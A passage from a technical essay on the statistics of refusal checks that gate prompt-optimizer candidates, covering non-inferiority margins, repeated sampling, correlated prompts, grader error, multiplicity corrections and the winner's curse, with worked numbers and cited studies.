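Zhang and colleagues simulated both rules on model upgrades. In one setting, with 512 test examples, the new model was worse than the old one by slightly more than the tolerance. The rule based on finding no significant harm released the new model in 92.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority test released it in 2.9%. A third rule, which required only that the measured drop be within the tolerance, released it in 41%.

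Failures of a refusal check are rare, so a simple exact version of the non-inferiority test is enough for the running example. The net rise in failures can't exceed the share of new failures, so if the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on new failures is below the margin, the bound on the net rise is too. This test is somewhat strict because it doesn't subtract repaired failures. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a test by Nam as the standard choice for paired data. Nam's test counts both new and repaired failures, but it relies on a large-sample approximation.

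Suppose the margin is two percentage points, which corresponds to the 3% candidate. Suppose also that each candidate repairs half of the current prompt's failures, or 0.5% of all requests. The sound candidate has 0.5% new failures, so its overall rate stays at 1%. The worse one has 2.5% new failures, which brings it to 3%. The two rules then compare as follows:

| Harmful prompts | Rule | Sound candidate passes | Worse candidate passes |
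|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No significant rise | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 50 | Non-inferiority | never | never |
| 313 | No significant rise | 99.5% | 46% |
| 313 | Non-inferiority | 79% | 1.5% |
| 500 | No significant rise | 99% | 20% |
| 500 | Non-inferiority | 89% | 0.5% |

With a two-point margin, the non-inferiority test can't pass anything on 50 prompts, because even a result with no new failures has an upper bound of 5.8%. Passing requires at least 149 prompts with no new failures. With 313 prompts, the test can allow two new failures.

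I would use the non-inferiority test for an acceptance gate, because wrongly keeping the current prompt misses a possible improvement, while wrongly replacing it may put a less safe system into use. But a gate with too few test prompts stops the optimizer altogether. Zhang and colleagues saw this in experiments on a public dataset of digits, where their procedure kept the old model in every run because the test had too little power.

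A candidate that doesn't pass may still be good. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compares versions of an agent on 15 tasks with a reward margin of 0.10. Four of its six variants fail, which the paper attributes to intervals wider than the margin rather than to evidence of harm. The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two versions are equal. In one experiment with no margin set in advance, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes intervals that include zero as showing only "no detectable incremental effect".

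### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine how many extra failures are acceptable. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests that researchers ask what smallest difference would make them reject the new treatment, and how much they would give up for its other advantages. A developer can express that smallest difference as a number of failures. If a system receives 10,000 harmful requests a month and its failure rate rises by two percentage points, it fails to refuse 200 more of them. That might be tolerable for mild insults but not for help with weapons, so different kinds of request may need different margins.

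Drug regulators have a more formal way to set the margin, but it is usually too lenient for refusal checks. According to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance starts from a cautious estimate of how much better the existing drug is than a placebo. The margin then typically has to preserve at least half of that benefit. If a safety instruction lowers a model's failure rate on harmful requests from 11% to 1%, preserving half the benefit would allow a candidate to fail on 6% of them, six times the current rate. The method is meant to show that a new drug still works, and a developer usually wants much more than that from a refusal check.

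A margin can also be relative, such as "no more than double the current failure rate". *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* discusses both kinds. The two can differ greatly when failures are rare. If the current prompt's true failure rate turns out to be 0.2% instead of 1%, a two-point margin lets it rise elevenfold, to 2.2%. A relative margin avoids this, but at 0.2% it would require a very large test. For a gate, an absolute margin combined with a fixed limit on the candidate's own failure rate seems more practical. The fixed limit also prevents the failure rate from drifting upward over repeated acceptances.

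Setting the margin at zero doesn't solve the problem, because random errors can make the check reject a good change. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated a gate for agents that edit their own instructions and tools, using simple programs in place of language models. Because of random errors, even a correct change could turn some right answers wrong, so the gate tolerated this in 0.5% of the cases that the current version got right. At the hardest setting, the gate still blocked the correct change in half the runs, even though it had about 8,000 stored cases to test on, far more than a typical refusal check.

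Smaller margins quickly become expensive. These are the fewest prompts that can satisfy each margin, assuming no new failures at all:

| Margin | Prompts without a new failure |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 59 |
| 2 points | 149 |
| 1 point | 299 |
| 0.5 points | 598 |

A check that allows for a few new failures needs many more prompts. To reach 80% power to pass the sound candidate above, which has 0.5% new failures, a check needs about 1,940 prompts with a one-point margin, compared with 386 with a two-point margin (the smallest test that can allow three new failures). *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests non-inferiority at a stricter one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which would raise the minimum for a two-point margin from 149 prompts to 183.

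The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) explains that a margin chosen afterwards could decide the outcome. The study fixed a margin of five percentage points for the accuracy a model may lose when another model challenges its answers. Its new method passed, with an interval from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1, but would have failed with a margin of one point.

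## Repeated answers, similar prompts and grading errors

The sample sizes so far assume that every test prompt gives one independent, correctly labelled answer. But a developer with only 50 harmful prompts might run each one five times and count 250 answers. Test sets also often contain several versions of the same request, and the grader is usually another language model, which sometimes mislabels answers. All three problems leave a check with less information than the number of answers suggests.

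### Five answers to each prompt

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Let p_i be the probability that the candidate fails on prompt i. The measured failure rate depends on which prompts the test happens to include, because p_i differs between prompts, and also on chance in each answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of variance. Write σ_between² for the variance of p_i across prompts, and σ_within² for the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of the answers to one prompt. With m prompts and r answers to each,

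variance of the measured rate = (σ_between² + σ_within²/r) / m

Extra answers shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both.

When every answer is either a failure or a refusal, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. Let ρ be the between-prompt share of that total, which is also the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Replacing σ_between² with ρp(1 − p) and σ_within² with (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) gives

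variance = [p(1 − p) / (mr)] × [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance of mr independent answers. Statisticians call the second factor the design effect, and dividing the number of answers by it gives the equivalent number of independent ones. With 50 prompts, five answers each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 250 answers count as about 83. More repeats add very little after that:

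| Answers to each of 50 prompts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 179 | 83 | 54 |
| 20 | 345 | 95 | 55 |
| Unlimited | 500 | 100 | 56 |

These equivalents describe the variance and are only a rough guide to the chance of a clean result. Suppose 6% of requests each draw a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, so the failure rate is 3% and ρ is about 0.48. Under the no-failures rule, this candidate passes 22% of the time with one answer per prompt and 5% of the time with five. If the 250 answers were independent, it would pass only 0.05% of the time. Repeats also increase false rejections. If only 2% of requests draw a harmful answer half the time, the failure rate is 1%, and the candidate is rejected 40% of the time with one answer per prompt and 62% of the time with five.

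Entering 250 clean answers into the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of 1.2%, which is far too low if the answers are correlated. A developer who doesn't know the correlation ρ can count prompts instead. If none of the 50 prompts produced a failure, the 5.8% bound holds whatever its value.

### Another answer or another prompt

Suppose the budget is T answers in total, so that T = mr. The variance becomes

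(r × σ_between² + σ_within²) / T

This is smallest at r = 1 whenever prompts differ at all, so adding a new prompt helps more than repeating one. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result, assuming new prompts are available and cost nothing extra.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first and then varied the wording of the instructions.

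Good harmful prompts do take work to write and check. If that work costs as much as w model runs per prompt, the best number of answers to each is

r = √[w × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If ρ = 0.5 and writing a prompt costs as much as nine runs, this gives three answers per prompt. However, a developer who uses the same prompts for all 40 candidates writes them only once. Each candidate's share of a prompt's cost is then less than a quarter of a run, so one answer per prompt is best again.

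Repeats make more sense once the developer runs out of prompts. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeats are also the right choice if the developer cares only about the requests in the test. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For a fixed list of requests, the between-prompt variance drops out, leaving σ_within²/(mr). However, developers normally use a refusal check to estimate how a model handles many requests that aren't on the list.

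### Majority labels and failure rates

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026, first released in December 2025) measured how often refusals change from run to run. It tested four fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. A language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

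Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of these prompts switched only between refusal and partial compliance, so counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average share of prompts with more than one label from 24.9% to 11.4%. Temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but labels still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts because of small numerical differences between runs and inconsistent grading.

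For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a few answers agree with the majority label:

| Temperature | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| All four pooled | 92.5% | 95.1% |

To get more than 97% agreement, Larsen recommends one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when mixing temperatures. At temperatures 0.7 and 1, only the full set of five answers reaches that level, and it does so automatically because those five answers define the majority. The data therefore can't show how many answers are enough at those temperatures.

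A refusal check needs an accurate failure rate rather than the majority label for each prompt. Suppose a candidate gives a harmful answer to each prompt 10% of the time. With enough repeats, the majority label for every prompt is "refusal", so counting majority labels gives a failure rate of zero. One answer to each of 50 prompts gives five failures on average, matching the true rate of 10%, even though a single answer disagrees with the majority 10% of the time. Developers who collect repeats should average them instead of taking a majority vote.

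Majority labels also don't show the risk that users will get a compliant answer by trying again. Among prompts that got at least one compliant answer in Larsen's data, the median expected number of attempts before a model complied was two.

Lowering the temperature makes labels more consistent, but it changes what the check measures. A request that the model answers harmfully 40% of the time at temperature 1 might always get a refusal at temperature 0. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, and shows that doing so can turn within-question variance into between-question variance, which repeated answers can't reduce. A refusal check should use the same temperature as the deployed system.

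### Variations on the same request

Different prompts can also produce correlated outcomes, for example if they come from the same template. The design effect for k prompts per template is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between outcomes for prompts that share a template.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this correlation at about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many versions of each template. Scores on a test of 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and a standard 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

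The design effect predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but Qiu measured 3.5. The 100-template test used a large share of the available templates, which made its score unusually stable and the measured increase larger. Qiu's corrected formula accounts for this and predicts the increase almost exactly.

Coding tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, at about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified. There, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A developer would have to measure the correlation for harmful prompts. If it were as high as it was for the maths templates, 50 harmful prompts made from ten templates would count as only about 13 independent prompts.

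Paired comparisons have the same problem. With five new failures and no repaired ones, the exact McNemar test just reaches significance (p = 0.031). If all five are versions of one request and always change together, they amount to one new failure, and the p-value should be 0.5.

Removing near-duplicates helps only with the most obvious similarities between prompts. Larsen filtered out prompts with nearly identical wording, which left 491 of AdvBench's 520. Such a filter would keep two differently worded requests for the same kind of malware.

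Having few templates also makes the correlation hard to estimate from the test itself. When Qiu resampled whole templates or projects to get better intervals, the 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations worked much better. An optimizer produces such data as it runs, because each candidate's results help to plan the next candidate's test.

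### A collapse in one category

An average over all harmful prompts can hide a large change in one kind of request. The 3% candidate in the running example might fail on 3% of requests in every category, or on 21% of requests in one of ten equal categories and 1% in the other nine. In the second case, five test prompts from the 21% category have a 31% chance of producing no failures.

Measuring the average failure rate on more requests doesn't always help. A candidate prompt that fails on 8.2% of requests in one category and 0.2% in the others has an average failure rate of 1%, the same as the current prompt.

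Real failure rates can vary widely between types of prompt. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, full compliance was 5.9% overall but 45.9% for copyright requests, which made up 112 of the 876 prompts. If both figures come from the same labels, copyright requests account for nearly all of the full compliance. That gap alone would make ρ at least about 0.42, so the value of 0.5 in the earlier example is plausible.

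The developer can fix this by setting a limit for each category, but then needs enough prompts in each one. The table shows approximate plans for ten categories. Each plan has at least a 95% chance of rejecting a candidate with the stated failure rate in one category, and at least a 95% chance of passing a candidate that fails on 1% of requests in every category.

| Failure rate to detect in one category | Prompts per category | Failures allowed per category | Total prompts |
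|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 2 | 300 |
| 10% | 89 | 4 | 890 |
| 3% | about 800 | 16 | about 8,000 |

Detecting a collapse in any category takes fewer prompts than the 521 needed to distinguish averages of 1% and 3%. Detecting a small rise in every category takes about 15 times as many. A sensible compromise is to set a loose limit for each category and a strict limit on the average, and to use larger samples only for the most dangerous requests.

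The number of prompts from each category should also stay the same from one test to the next. On MATH-500, another set of maths problems, Qiu compared tests that drew whole groups of problems at random with tests that kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed. Standard 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix changed and 99% of the time when it was fixed.

### How grading errors raise the sample size

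Suppose the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of refusals. A candidate with true failure rate p then has a measured rate of

s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s is 90% and f is 1%, the 1% candidate measures 1.89% and the 3% candidate measures 3.67%. The gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.78, and the higher rates bring more noise. In the formula for two separate groups of prompts, the number needed rises from about 600 to about 1,050 per version:

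| Failures caught | Refusals wrongly flagged | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 605 |
| 90% | 0% | 675 |
| 100% | 1% | 910 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,050 |
| 90% | 5% | 2,675 |

Wrong flags do more harm than missed failures because refusals vastly outnumber failures. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of refusals, the no-failures rule on 50 prompts would reject 39% of candidates that never fail. The larger plan, which allows nine failures in 521 prompts, normally passes a candidate with a 1% failure rate 96% of the time, but with this grader the plan passes such a candidate only about 48% of the time.

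Random grading errors remove much of the advantage of pairing because they create discordant pairs in both directions. If the candidate newly fails on 2% of prompts and fixes no earlier failures, the approximate paired formula requires about 307 prompts with perfect grading, and about 755 with this grader if its errors on the two versions' answers are independent.

A grader's missed failures matter most when it reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production grader that caught only about a fifth of the problems in an agent's conversations. In one batch it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If a refusal grader that weak flagged none of 50 responses, the upper bound on the true failure rate would be 29%, instead of the 5.8% for a grader that misses nothing.

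### Measured grader errors

Even a good grader can make too many mistakes for a check meant to detect failure rates of 1% to 3%. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the researchers reviewed 624 graded answers to jailbreak prompts. The grader wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe answers (2.3%) and missed 3 of 366 harmful ones (0.8%). With those error rates, the comparison of 1% with 3% would need about 1,340 prompts per version.

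Recognizing a refusal seems easier than judging harm. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two graders with human labels on 185 answers. The graders matched the humans on 182 and 183 answers when deciding whether the model had refused, but only 178 and 177 when deciding whether the answer was unsafe. Even on refusals, both graders had error rates above 1%.

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models written safety policies and records of an agent's actions, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. When the researchers repeated identical requests at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdict pairs differed. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, as three human annotators confirmed. For one model, moving the exceptions to the front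 raised the share of changed verdicts 9.1 percentage points above the share from repetition alone. When two of the four smaller models judged identical records, they agreed 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the pair.

Rewording caused no extra changes in the verdicts of the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although 6.3% of its repeated verdicts disagreed. These rates may overstate the problem for a refusal check, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases. Even so, a developer should keep the grader and its instructions fixed during optimization, and regrade the current prompt's answers after any change to either.

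Using several graders can help more than repeating answers. Messing had three models grade answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while random variation between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders, each with three versions of the instructions, cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The gain may be smaller when a check compares two prompts with the same grader, because a grader that is equally strict with both shifts both scores in the same direction.

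### Correcting for the grader

If a developer knows s and f, the measured rate can be converted back to an estimate of the true one:

estimated failure rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction and also accounts for the uncertainty in s and f, which developers must estimate from human-labelled answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limit instead. For the grader above, a true limit of 3% becomes a measured limit of 3.67%. The paper's test then lowers the cutoff to allow for errors in estimating s and f.

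That allowance can be large when failures are rare. If f is 1% and the developer estimates it from 100 human-labelled refusals, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, half the difference between the 1% and 3% candidates. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points takes roughly 2,500 labelled refusals, and running more test prompts doesn't reduce it.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on every version's answers, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. This may not hold. In Larsen's data, the grader contradicted itself on pairs of identical answers 0.44% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A candidate prompt that changes how the model words its refusals could also shift the grader's error rate, and the check would then register a change in failures even if the true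 number stayed the same.

For a small refusal check, having a person read every answer the grader flags is usually simpler. If that person removes all the wrong flags, the comparison in the running example needs about 675 prompts per version instead of 1,050. At the error rates above, that means reading about 37 answers.

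## What happens when many candidates are checked and one is chosen

The error rates so far are for one candidate checked once. An optimizer gives bad candidates dozens of chances to pass, and it may even select them over sound ones.

### How false passes multiply

Suppose that 10 of the 40 candidates in the running example fail on 3% of harmful requests and the other 30 fail on 1%. Suppose also that the ten have the highest task scores. With 50 prompts and no failures allowed, each of the ten has a 22% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that none of them passes is 0.782^10, or about 9%. The other 91% of the time, at least one passes, and the optimizer adopts one of the ten because they all outscore the other 30. With only three such candidates, the chance of a false pass would still be 52%.

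On average, about 18 sound candidates and two bad ones pass, so 11% of those that pass are bad. If task scores were unrelated to refusals, the adopted candidate would be bad about 11% of the time. That rises to 91% under the assumption that bad candidates do better on tasks, which Zhao and colleagues' results with stored experience make plausible.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests made. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), a guideline from the European drug regulator, gives the example of a trial that tests five subgroups at a 2.5% error rate each and so has a 12% chance of at least one false positive. According to the guideline, the problem arises whenever someone can choose the most favourable of several results, and only then. The same is true of a refusal check. If the optimizer picked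 the top task scorer first, checked only that candidate and kept the current prompt if it failed, the chance of adopting a bad candidate would be 22%.

### When all candidates answer the same prompts

An optimizer will usually run every candidate on the same 50 harmful prompts, so the results aren't independent. Suppose the ten bad candidates fail on exactly the same requests. A test set that happens to miss those requests passes all ten, and any other test set rejects all ten. The chance that at least one passes is then only 22%. Partial overlap gives something in between:

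| Requests on which all ten fail | Other requests on which each fails independently | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3% | 91% |
| 1% | 2% | 60% |
| 2% | 1% | 36% |
| 3% | none | 22% |

Every row averages about 2.2 false passes. With more overlap, fewer optimization runs go wrong, but when one does, many bad candidates pass at once. Repeating the check on the same prompts wouldn't help, because they don't include the requests that would expose the problem.

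Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Accounting for this similarity let the researchers guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same test set.

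Candidates from one optimizer share a model and often much of their text, so their failures probably overlap. The share of prompts on which two candidates agree is a poor measure of that overlap. Two candidates that fail independently on 3% of requests still agree on 94% of them, because both refuse nearly everything. The developer would have to count how many failures coincide, but a 50-prompt check produces only one or two failures per bad candidate, which is too few to measure overlap. Without better data, I would plan for the 91%.

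### Correcting a test that looks for safety

A multiplicity correction makes each test stricter to keep the family-wise error rate at the intended level. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted family-wise rate by the number of tests. With a 5% family-wise rate and 40 candidates, each test is allowed an error rate of 0.125%. The family-wise rate stays within that 5% limit however much the candidates' failures overlap. The correction can make a refusal check safer or less safe, depending on the null hypothesis.

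If the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unsafe, with a failure rate of at least 3%, a false positive means passing an unsafe candidate. The correction makes this less likely but requires a larger test. The number of clean prompts needed to pass a candidate rises from 99 to 220. The plan from the acceptance-sampling calculation, which passes a candidate with a 1% failure rate at least 95% of the time, grows from 521 prompts with nine failures allowed to about 1,070 with 16 allowed. Testing 40 candidates under that plan takes roughly 42,800 model runs instead of 20,840.

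Without the correction, the 521-prompt plan would pass at least one of the ten bad candidates about 40% of the time if their results were independent. With the correction, the chance is at most 1.25%.

### Correcting a test that looks for harm

Suppose the null hypothesis is that refusals haven't dropped, and the check rejects a candidate only if it finds a significant rise in failures. A false positive then discards a sound candidate. Correcting for 40 candidates makes false positives rarer by making the check less sensitive, so more bad candidates pass.

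If a candidate repairs no failures, the exact McNemar test requires five new failures for a significant result at the 5% level. After the correction, it requires ten. With 335 prompts, the correction reduces the chance of detecting a candidate with 2% new failures from 80% to 14%. Getting back to 80% would take about 625 prompts.

The table shows both corrections for a fixed number of prompts. For the second null hypothesis, the 1% candidate behaves exactly like the current prompt, and the 3% candidate adds failures on another 2% of requests.

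| Null hypothesis | Prompts | Rule | 1% candidate passes | 3% candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 521 | Uncorrected: up to 9 failures | 96% | 4.9% |
| Unsafe | 521 | Corrected: up to 4 failures | 40% | 0.05% |
| No drop | 335 | Uncorrected: fewer than 5 new failures | always | 20% |
| No drop | 335 | Corrected: fewer than 10 new failures | always | 86% |

Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial uses many tests to flag possible side effects. EMEA calls adjusting for multiplicity in this case "counterproductive", but according to *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, the international guideline ICH E9 describes an adjustment as useful even if missed harms are the greater concern. I think EMEA's position is better for an acceptance gate, because a false alarm rejects only one candidate.

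Even without the correction, the absence of an alarm isn't evidence of safety. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* describes a trial of 171 patients that reported "no significant increase" in adverse events, although its test had only 13% power to detect a difference of the size observed.

### Several limits for one candidate

A developer who sets a separate limit for each category of harmful request also runs many tests, but these don't need the same correction. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain the reasoning behind Spotify's rules for product experiments. Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for guardrail metrics, which a product change must not worsen by more than a set margin. If the change has to pass all of these tests, each one can keep a 5% error rate. A harmful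 change must pass the test for the metric it damages, and the other tests can only make rejection more likely.

Applying a separate limit to each category makes a sound candidate more likely to be rejected. With ten categories and a 95% chance of passing each test, a sound candidate passes all ten about 60% of the time if the results are independent, and only 50% in the worst case. For the overall chance to be at least 95% however the results are related, each test must pass a sound candidate 99.5% of the time.

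When the null hypothesis is "unsafe", the test still needs the Bonferroni correction for the 40 candidates because the optimizer needs only one of them to pass, even though that candidate must pass every category.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The chosen candidate's measured score also tends to be too high, because each score is partly true quality and partly luck, and the highest scorer has usually had more luck than most. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this winner's curse. Suppose the winner measures 70% on tasks but its true score is 64%, while the best candidate's true score is 66%. The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus its own true score, or 6 points. The global winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus the best candidate's true score, or 4 points. The 2-point difference is the regret, the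 true quality lost by picking the wrong candidate. For refusals, the selective version matters more, because users get the candidate the optimizer adopted.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how large the effect should be in an optimizer. In their model, the optimizer writes K candidates from one current prompt and compares each with the current prompt on the same n test items. For candidate k,

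measured gain = true gain + c + η_k

The true gains follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. All candidates share the error c because they are tested on the same items and compared with the same current prompt. If the current prompt happened to do badly on these items, every candidate looks better than it is. The error η_k is specific to candidate k and has standard deviation e_η. All of these terms are independent, and both errors are normally distributed with mean zero on a fresh test set.

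The shared error can't affect which candidate wins, since it moves all the scores together. The measured gains therefore spread around their own average with standard deviation

σ = √(s² + e_η²)

The winner's expected lead over that average is κσ, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.16 for 40). Only part of that lead is real. The share of the variance that comes from true differences is

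h = s² / (s² + e_η²)

and the winner's expected true lead is h times its measured lead. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. On average, the winner's measured gain is too high by

(1 − h) × κσ

Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 50 test tasks, if two candidates typically get different results on 16% of them, the noise in each candidate's score, e_η, is about 4 points. The standard deviation of the measured gains, σ, is then 5 points, and the share of their variance that comes from true differences, h, is 0.36. The best of 40 candidates measures about 10.8 points above the average, but its true lead is 3.9 points, so its score is 6.9 points too high. The score would be 3.3 points too high with four candidates and 50 tasks, and 2.4 points too high with 40 candidates and 200 tasks.

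### What acceptance adds to the error

This calculation covers the best-scoring candidate whether or not the optimizer adopts it. A greedy optimizer adopts that candidate only if it scores better than the current prompt, and this condition adds to the error when most candidates are worse than the current prompt.

Hu and Tang illustrate this with a single candidate whose true gain is −e, where e is also the standard deviation of the measurement error. Its measured gain is accurate on average across all tests, but it can be adopted only when the error exceeds e, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the candidate appears to improve the system by about 0.5e when it actually makes it worse by e.

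The shared error also matters here because it averages zero over all generations, but not over those in which the optimizer adopts a candidate. Adoption is more likely when the current prompt has, by chance, tested worse than it really is.

If the candidate errors are independent and the developer knows μ, s and e, the best rule for a single decision is to adopt the winner only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². With an average true gain of −2 points, s = 3 and e = 4, that threshold is 3.6 points. A greedy rule, which uses a threshold of zero, is best only if the average candidate is exactly as good as the current prompt.

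### Selecting on safety or on task score

How the winner's curse affects refusals depends on what the optimizer maximizes. Some developers might use a penalized score, such as the task score minus a penalty for each harmful answer. The optimizer then favours candidates that were lucky on the harmful prompts, and the more candidates it tries, the further the winner's measured failure rate tends to fall below its true rate. Suppose all candidates have a true failure rate of 3% on harmful requests and do equally well on tasks. With 300 harmful prompts and independent results, the winner's measured failure rate would average about 1.6% if the optimizer tried ten candidates and 1.1% if it tried 40.

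With a pass-or-reject check, the optimizer picks the passing candidate with the best task score. Passing depends partly on luck. Under a rule that allows up to five failures in 300 harmful prompts, a candidate with a true failure rate of 3% has an average measured rate of 1.4% when it passes. That average is the same whether the optimizer tries ten candidates or 40, as long as luck on the tasks is unrelated to luck on the harmful prompts. However, trying more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes, and the optimizer may then select it for its task score.

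The normal distribution in Hu and Tang's model doesn't suit rare failures. If a candidate's true failure rate is 3%, its measured rate on 50 prompts has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the model would put the lowest of 40 such rates at about −2.2%. A measured rate can't fall below zero, and at least one of the 40 would almost certainly be zero if the results were independent. The chosen candidate's measured failure rate would then be three points too low, the largest underestimate possible for a true rate of 3%.

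Ties are another problem. In the running example, about 20 of the 40 candidates would refuse all 50 prompts, so even a penalized score would rank them by task score alone. In Hu and Tang's experiments with MIPROv2, six to nine candidates tied for the top score in three of ten runs with 16 validation items, and MIPROv2 kept the first candidate, which was the starting prompt.

Shrinkage also requires an estimate of the noise, which comes from test items where candidates give different results. If every candidate refuses every prompt, there are no such items, and the estimated noise is zero. The Clopper–Pearson bound and the binomial calculations above avoid this problem because they use the number of failures directly.

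### Experiments with reused test sets

Hu and Tang tested their model on accuracy in three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school maths (GSM8K). They didn't measure refusals, so applying their results to a refusal check is an inference.

In most of the experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model received the current prompt and four of its mistakes, then wrote four candidates. The loop scored the candidates on the same selection set in every generation. The researchers kept 600 other items out of the loop to estimate true accuracy.

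In runs where the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out items, only 4% to 39% of candidates after the first generation improved on the current prompt, depending on the setting. With a selection set of 16 items, the winner's true lead over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The model predicted these ratios with an average error of 0.064. It assumed that true gains were normally distributed, and using the observed distribution instead reduced the error to 0.034 because some candidates were far worse than a normal distribution would suggest.

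The main study was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and design before the first run. It used four combinations of model and task, with nine arms and eight random seeds each. Three arms used greedy acceptance with 16, 64 or 256 selection items. The other six tried three stricter rules with 16 and 64 items. These are the results for greedy acceptance, where the overstatement is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy, in percentage points:

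| Setting | Overstatement, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with a selection set of 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in three settings and just short of significant on Banking77 (p = 0.058). A larger selection set always made the score more accurate but clearly improved the final prompt only on TREC.

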